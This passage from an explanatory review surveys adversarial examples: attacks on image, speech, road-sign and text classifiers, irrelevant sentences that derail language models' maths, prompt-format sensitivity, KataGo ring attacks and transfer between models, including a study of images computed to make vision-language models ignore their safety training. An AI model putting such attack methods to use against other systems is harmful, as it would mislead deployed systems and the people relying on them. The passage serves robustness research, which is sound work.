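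The researchers avoided this problem in a second test by showing the same pictures to 17 other robust classifiers that had played no part in making them. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average and with one another 67.2% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were chosen to make robust classifiers disagree, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pictures. Among the 17, classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often.

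Robust networks still share something with biological vision. Reznik and colleagues cite studies in which pictures optimised to change robust networks' outputs or internal activity also influenced people's answers and responses in monkeys' visual cortex. In 2020, Golan and colleagues used MNIST and CIFAR-10 to make pictures on which an ordinary and a robust network disagreed, and people tended to agree with the robust one. Adversarial training may therefore bring a network closer to human judgement without making it agree with people everywhere.

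Reznik and colleagues suggest training classifiers to model what the pictures in each class look like, as well as how to tell the classes apart. This would give the network some guidance in regions that adversarial training doesn't reach. In the 2020 study, classifiers of this kind predicted people's choices better than the other classifiers did, but nobody has yet shown that they do so on ImageNet.

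## How widely the effect occurs

Adversarial examples affect many kinds of system besides the digit and photograph classifiers in which researchers first studied them. An attack's success rate depends on what the attacker knows, how much they may change the input and what the system does, so the rate for one kind of system does not reliably predict the rate for another.

### Image classifiers

An attacker who knows the parameters of an ordinary convolutional network, which scans a picture with small filters, can almost always fool it. With a budget of 8/255, attacks reduce an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 0%, and Sutton and colleagues' gradient search fooled ResNet50 on 94% of ImageNet pictures. Networks that do other visual tasks are vulnerable too. Akhtar and colleagues cite attacks on networks that label every pixel, find objects in a picture or follow an object through a video.

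Vision transformers at first seemed more robust than convolutional networks. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) traces many of the early claims to unfair comparisons between large transformers with a lot of pre-training and smaller convolutional networks. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites two fairer comparisons, by Bai and colleagues in 2021 and Mo and colleagues in 2022, in which transformers were not inherently harder to attack.

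Transformers do better than convolutional networks on some difficult natural photographs. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs selected because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them, transformers were 28.1% accurate, against 6.5% for comparable convolutional networks of the ResNet type. This comparison isn't quite fair either, because the selection puts other ResNets at a disadvantage.

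### Larger models and more data

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, attacked 36 ImageNet classifiers, which ranged from 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters. The attacks used no gradients and had no limit on the size of the change. They made six kinds of visible change, including random colour shifts, semi-transparent geometric patterns and artistic renderings of the object. The success rate is the share of pictures classified correctly before the change that were misclassified after it, averaged over the six kinds.

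The attacks succeeded almost half the time against a ResNet50, but only 10.3% of the time against the largest version of DINOv2, a network that learned from pictures without labels. Models trained to match pictures with text, such as CLIP, averaged 27.9%, and models trained on labelled pictures averaged 34.3%. Across all 36 models, the researchers fitted the formula

success rate (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀(training pictures) − 12.53 log₁₀(parameters)

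A model with ten times as many parameters tends to have a success rate 12.5 percentage points lower, while ten times as many training pictures lower it by only about half a point. An analysis of the amount of data alone gave a difference of 3.2 points, but that figure partly reflects model size, because larger models usually train on more data.

The formula fits some models badly. For the largest DINOv2, with 1.14 billion parameters and 142 million training images, it gives about 20%, twice the measured rate. Zimmerli and colleagues think carefully selected training data explains the difference. The models also varied in architecture and training method, so the formula can't predict how much a particular model would gain from more parameters.

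None of this covers small perturbations computed from gradients. For those, Zimmerli and colleagues cite a 2023 study of adversarial training on ImageNet in which larger networks generally had higher robust accuracy. But Bartoldson and colleagues forecast that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take an enormous amount of compute. This suggests that making networks larger won't be enough to make them fully robust.

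### Speech and physical objects

In 2018, Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, a network that turns recordings into text. They had its parameters and used its gradients to make small changes to the sound wave. Every attack succeeded, and they could make DeepSpeech transcribe a recording as any phrase they chose, even though the altered sound wave was more than 99.9% similar to the original. The attack worked when they fed the altered file directly to the network, but not when they played the sound through a loudspeaker and recorded it again.

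Attacks on physical objects face the same problem, because camera angle, distance and lighting all change the pixels. Attackers therefore look for one change that works on average across many simulated views. Eykholt and colleagues did this in 2018 for a road-sign classifier whose parameters they had. Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made the classifier give the wrong label they had chosen in 100% of laboratory pictures and 84.8% of video frames taken from a moving car. The same year, Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern that an ImageNet classifier labelled "rifle" from most angles.

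The stickers are easy to see, though a driver would still recognise the sign. Physical attacks usually need larger changes than digital ones because a camera would lose differences of one or two grey levels. The road-sign test also used a classifier that the researchers had trained themselves, not a car's full system, which could combine many frames with other information, such as a map.

### What counts as a small change to a text

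An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but cannot change a word by a similarly small amount. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers. Changing those numbers slightly would usually produce a list that matches no token, so nobody could type the result. The number of altered letters is also a poor measure of how small a change is, since changing one letter turns "now" into "not" and can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

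For text, researchers restrict the kind of change rather than its size in the input space. Huq and Pervin (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*, sort attacks by whether they alter characters, replace words or add sentences. In one of their examples, from a 2018 study by Alzantot and colleagues, a network classified a film review as negative with 78.0% confidence. After the attack replaced five words, including "terrible" with "horrific" and "kids" with "youngsters", the network classified it as positive with 59.8% confidence.

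Adding irrelevant text to a question should not change the right answer. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) tested this on a network that answered questions about tables. The researchers worked out which words the network relied on when it chose an operation, such as finding a minimum, and built phrases that contained these words but added nothing to the question. Four such phrases together cut accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%. Phrases made from words the network mostly ignored cut it only to 27.1%. As with pictures, a chosen change lowered accuracy far more than an arbitrary one of about the same size.

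### Unrelated sentences in maths problems

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, searched for text that, when added to a maths problem, makes modern language models get it wrong. One language model proposed an addition, the model under attack answered the altered problem, and a third model checked the answer. If the answer was right, the first model tried again, up to 20 times. This method needs many answers from the attacked model but no access to its parameters. The researchers therefore ran the search on DeepSeek V3 and then tried the additions they found on DeepSeek R1, a slower model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

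The search succeeded on 574 of the 1,618 problems that V3 had solved, or 35%. R1 appeared to fail on 114 of the 574, or 20%. But in a manual check of these cases, only 60% of the altered problems still had their original meaning, and R1 answered about 80% of those incorrectly, so roughly half of the apparent successes were genuine.

From these, Rajeev and colleagues picked three sentences that don't depend on the problem and added them to 225 new problems. The next table shows the error rate with each sentence as a multiple of the usual error rate. The second model is smaller and was trained on R1's answers.

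| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| The fact that cats sleep for most of their lives | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| A question whether the answer might be around 175 | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

According to the paper's summary, the sentence about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. But in these results, it had no effect on R1 and raised the smaller model's error rate by about a quarter. The question about 175 had the largest effect on R1, but it suggests an answer, so it isn't really irrelevant.

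R1's threefold increase is from 1.5% to 4.5%, or from about 3 of the 225 problems to about 10. The 4.5% includes every problem that R1 got wrong with any of the three sentences, so R1 had three chances to fail. If 1.5% is the error rate for a single attempt and errors are independent, R1 would give at least one wrong answer in three attempts at the unaltered problem about 4.4% of the time. The results for single sentences don't have this flaw, but they depend on only a handful of wrong answers.

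### Irrelevant text and the models of 2026

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) ran a larger test on newer models. They created ten texts of about 10,000 tokens each, made up of random strings of letters, to insert before the questions. For each question, they compared 20 answers given with these texts to 20 given without them. The models answered without a separate reasoning stage or, where that wasn't possible, with the minimum reasoning allowed.

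Overall accuracy usually changed little, but this hid changes in both directions. Suppose the added text makes a model fail 5 of 100 questions that it always got right, and solve 5 others that it always got wrong. Its accuracy stays the same, although its results on 10 questions have reversed. The researchers therefore also measured instability, the average size of the change in accuracy on a question, which is 10% in this example. Another measure is the average fall in accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of the questions, which is 50% here. They subtracted an estimate of how much each measure would show by chance. These are the results for MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects:

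| Model | Accuracy without added text | Change in accuracy (points) | Instability | Fall on worst-affected tenth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6% | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3% | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8% | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4% | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3% | 47.3 |
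| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4% | −0.6 | 3.6% | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9% | 17.6 |

GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models that answered without reasoning, but its results also changed. Even ten tokens of made-up words had a measurable effect, and longer texts generally had a larger one. Random web pages and earlier questions and answers also changed GPT-5.4's results, partly on the same questions. Most of GPT-5.4's new errors on MMLU-Pro were calculation mistakes.

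Reasoning reduced the problem. When GPT-4.1 worked through each question step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3% to 1.3%, and the drop on the worst-affected tenth of questions shrank from 19.7 to 6.4 points. GPT-5.4 improved sharply with a low level of reasoning. Raising the level from medium to high did not make GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 any more stable on the worst-affected questions.

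More accurate models weren't always more robust. Zhang and colleagues compared two small open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. On an older version of the benchmark, post-training raised Gemma 4 12B's accuracy from 58.5% to 78.5%, but the fall on its worst-affected tenth grew from 24.5 to 40.7 points. Qwen3.5-9B showed a smaller change of the same kind.

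The researchers didn't choose the text to cause errors, so these tests are more like tests with random noise than adversarial attacks. A deliberate search might well find text that causes more errors. Irrelevant text still changes some answers in 2026, but the results don't show whether the three sentences from 2025 would still mislead the newest models.

Recent models also make errors that look similar but have little to do with irrelevant text. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, answers that this is incorrect and then gives 5 + 8 = 13 as the correct answer. It does the same for most small sums, though the exceptions include many sums of two equal numbers. Rewording the question made little difference, so the model is consistently wrong on these sums, but its answers to them don't predict its answers to the others.

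*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted an arithmetic error in a chain of reasoning that each model then had to continue. Accuracy fell by 18% on average, but by only 7% for GPT-5.2 and 3% for a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. A false intermediate result is relevant to the answer, so this tests whether a model notices mistakes, which is harder than ignoring an irrelevant fact, such as one about cats.

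### How an unrelated sentence lowers the right answer's score

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, examined the internals of five open models, the newest from 2024. Like an image classifier, a language model gives each possible next token a logit. The researchers put different sentences before the words "The capital of Germany is" and recorded how the logit for "Berlin" changed.

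| Text placed before the question | Change in the logit for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

In this example, an irrelevant sentence about computers lowered the logit for "Berlin" almost as much as a false statement about Germany did. If that logit falls by 2.3 and an alternative's logit stays the same, the odds of "Berlin" against that alternative fall by a factor of about ten.

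Attention heads collect information from earlier tokens and add it to the representation of the current one. Each head has a fixed total of attention to divide among the tokens. Kukreja and colleagues found a small group of heads that shifted part of their attention to the irrelevant sentence. These heads then promoted words connected with that sentence and contributed less to the right answer. Their contribution fell mainly because they collected less information from the question, and to a lesser extent because of anything in the irrelevant sentence that counted against "Berlin".

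The researchers then stopped about ten heads in each model, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the added text. This restored 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks and kept most of the benefit of helpful text. The heads therefore cause part of the problem, but it is unclear how far they explain the results for newer models. Zhang and colleagues point out that their made-up words hardly overlap with the questions or answers, so copying words from the added text can't be the whole explanation.

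### Formatting and wording

A language model's accuracy can also depend on how a prompt is formatted. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises tests by Sclar and colleagues, who varied features such as spacing, capital letters and separators without changing the meaning. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. For GPT-3.5, the largest difference was 56 points, but the median across 53 tasks was 6.4. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt shifted accuracy by up to 30 points.

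A model can score lower without getting more answers wrong. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared five kinds of formatting instructions on four models and seven tasks, with 140,000 answers in total. Much of the difference in accuracy depended on whether the scoring program could read the answer. A model that gives the right answer in the wrong format has failed to follow an instruction, which can be just as serious when other software uses the answer, but its answer to the question hasn't changed.

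Larger language models tend to be less affected by small changes to their input, with exceptions. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) added irrelevant numbers to complex maths problems and found a clear loss of accuracy only in the smallest Llama-2 model, which has 7 billion parameters. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a comparison in which more capable models were less sensitive to format, though even GPT-4 was still affected. Llama-2-70B-chat, the largest model of its family, still had a gap of 45 points between its best and worst prompts, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). Zimmerli and colleagues also cite a study of deliberate attacks in which larger language models were not consistently more robust. Most of these figures come from models several generations old, so they don't show how much formatting affects current ones.

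### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

In 2022, Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games, even though Go programs play far better than any person and the rules limit an attacker to legal moves. The opponent learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's parameters or gradients.

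In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The opponent got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a smaller group and then captured the whole ring. KataGo badly misjudges how safe such rings are, although amateurs can easily learn to defend them. People can also carry out the attack themselves.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had started at most a few tenths of a percent of its training games from positions like those in the attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds alternating between training KataGo against the latest opponent and training a new opponent against the repaired KataGo. After each repair, they trained fresh opponents. In the next table, "search" is the number of positions KataGo examines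 per move, and 64 is enough for superhuman play.

| Version of KataGo | Opponent's method | KataGo's search | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no repair | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, trained on attack positions | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on attack positions | Repeatedly gets KataGo to give up two stones | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, trained on attack positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
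| After nine rounds | Ring from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | New ring | 512 | 81% |

Each repair worked against the attacks it was made for. The version trained on attack positions never lost to the original opponent, and the version from the nine rounds beat nearly all the earlier opponents most of the time. But new opponents found variations that the repaired versions could not handle. To people, these rings looked only subtly different and were no harder to defend. The last opponent in the table needed less than 5% of the computation that went into the KataGo version it beat. With longer searches, that version was harder to beat than the original, so the repairs did have some effect.

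The third repair replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the architecture. Ring attacks beat the new program too. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never need to learn to evaluate such rings.

The opponent beats KataGo by playing legal moves until the board reaches a kind of position that is rare in ordinary games, not by slightly altering a position that KataGo would otherwise judge correctly. The defeats are therefore examples of how a network's good behaviour in one region of inputs doesn't predict good behaviour in another.

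### Transfer between models

Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that perturbations made for one digit classifier often fooled others. Later work found that universal perturbations transferred between large convolutional networks. Transfer is weaker between convolutional networks and transformers. According to *In Transformer We Trust?*, a single perturbation is unlikely to fool both, so combining the two types can make a system more robust to attackers who can't see its parameters.

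Adversarial phrases can also transfer between networks. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) describes phrases that often misled a simple reading-comprehension network when added to a text. The same phrases worked to some degree on three other networks that represented words differently or had a different architecture. The apparent 20% transfer from DeepSeek V3 to R1 is a less demanding case because the two models are closely related.

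When text hasn't been tuned to any model, its effect on one model's answer to a question doesn't seem to help predict its effect on another's. Zhang and colleagues compared how the made-up words changed models' results on each MMLU-Pro question, and found an average correlation between models of 0.00. The 10% of questions on which one model lost most overlapped with another model's worst 10% only slightly more than chance would predict.

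Attackers can also find inputs that make language models ignore their safety training. In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether images made for this purpose transfer between models that answer questions about pictures. They used more than 40 open models and computed the images from the models' gradients. The images worked well on the models they were made for but rarely on others, except when the models were very similar. These models share fewer easily found weaknesses than ordinary image classifiers do, though the failed attempts don't prove that no transferable image exists.

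### Experiments on people

Perturbations computed from networks can also affect people, though much less. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues made perturbations that fooled a group of image classifiers and showed the altered pictures to people for less than a tenth of a second. The perturbations shifted people's answers towards the wrong class. People also make mistakes on unaltered pictures when they see them that briefly, so the experiment left open whether the effect would persist if they looked for longer.

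In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues tested people without a time limit. In a typical trial, people saw two altered copies of the same picture, such as a vase, and were asked which looked more like a cat. Only one copy had a perturbation that pushed networks towards "cat". People picked that copy more often than the 50% expected from guessing, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 out of 255. The preference was reliable across many trials but slight, and the rate was much closer to 50% than to the near-certain success of such attacks on networks.

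This test can detect a very weak influence because people must choose a copy even if neither looks like a cat. Someone who prefers one copy would still call both vases. The result shows that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same faint patterns, but it doesn't show that small perturbations make people misidentify objects.

People also cope better than most networks with visible changes. Zimmerli and colleagues showed six people pictures from ten easily distinguished classes, covered by one of the geometric patterns at several strengths. The participants averaged more than 93% correct at every strength. At the greatest strength, even the best networks misclassified about 13% of the pictures that people got right. The human figures are rough because there were only 25 pictures at each strength. A ResNet50 trained on such patterns came close to human accuracy, but this kind of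 training did not carry over to patterns in new colours.

### What is thinly documented

The strongest attacks need gradients, and if a model's parameters are secret, only its developer can compute them. Outside researchers can therefore measure worst-case robustness well for open models but not for many of the most widely used ones. For instance, the tests on GPT-5.5 with made-up words measure how often an arbitrary text changes an answer, but the worst text an attacker could find might have a much larger effect.

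There is even less evidence about harm. Researchers usually attack a copy of a model under conditions they control, so a high success rate measures what an attacker could do rather than how often attacks happen. Huq and Pervin describe a 2017 test by Hosseini and colleagues on a service in actual use, Google and Jigsaw's Perspective, which scores online comments for toxicity. The researchers lowered its scores by putting dots or spaces inside toxic words or by swapping letters. This was still a demonstration, and any reader could see the edits.

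The best-documented attacks by real adversaries are the early ones on spam filters, which used edits anyone could see. Zimmerli and colleagues name content moderation and self-driving cars as systems that attackers might target today, but their examples come from research rather than recorded incidents.

A lack of recorded harm from adversarial examples is hard to interpret. Some attacks may go unnoticed, because an error caused by an invisible perturbation looks like any other error unless someone keeps the exact input and examines it. Attackers also often have easier methods. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or take it down without knowing anything about the car's network. Without systematic records of failures in deployed systems, nobody can tell how much each explanation contributes.
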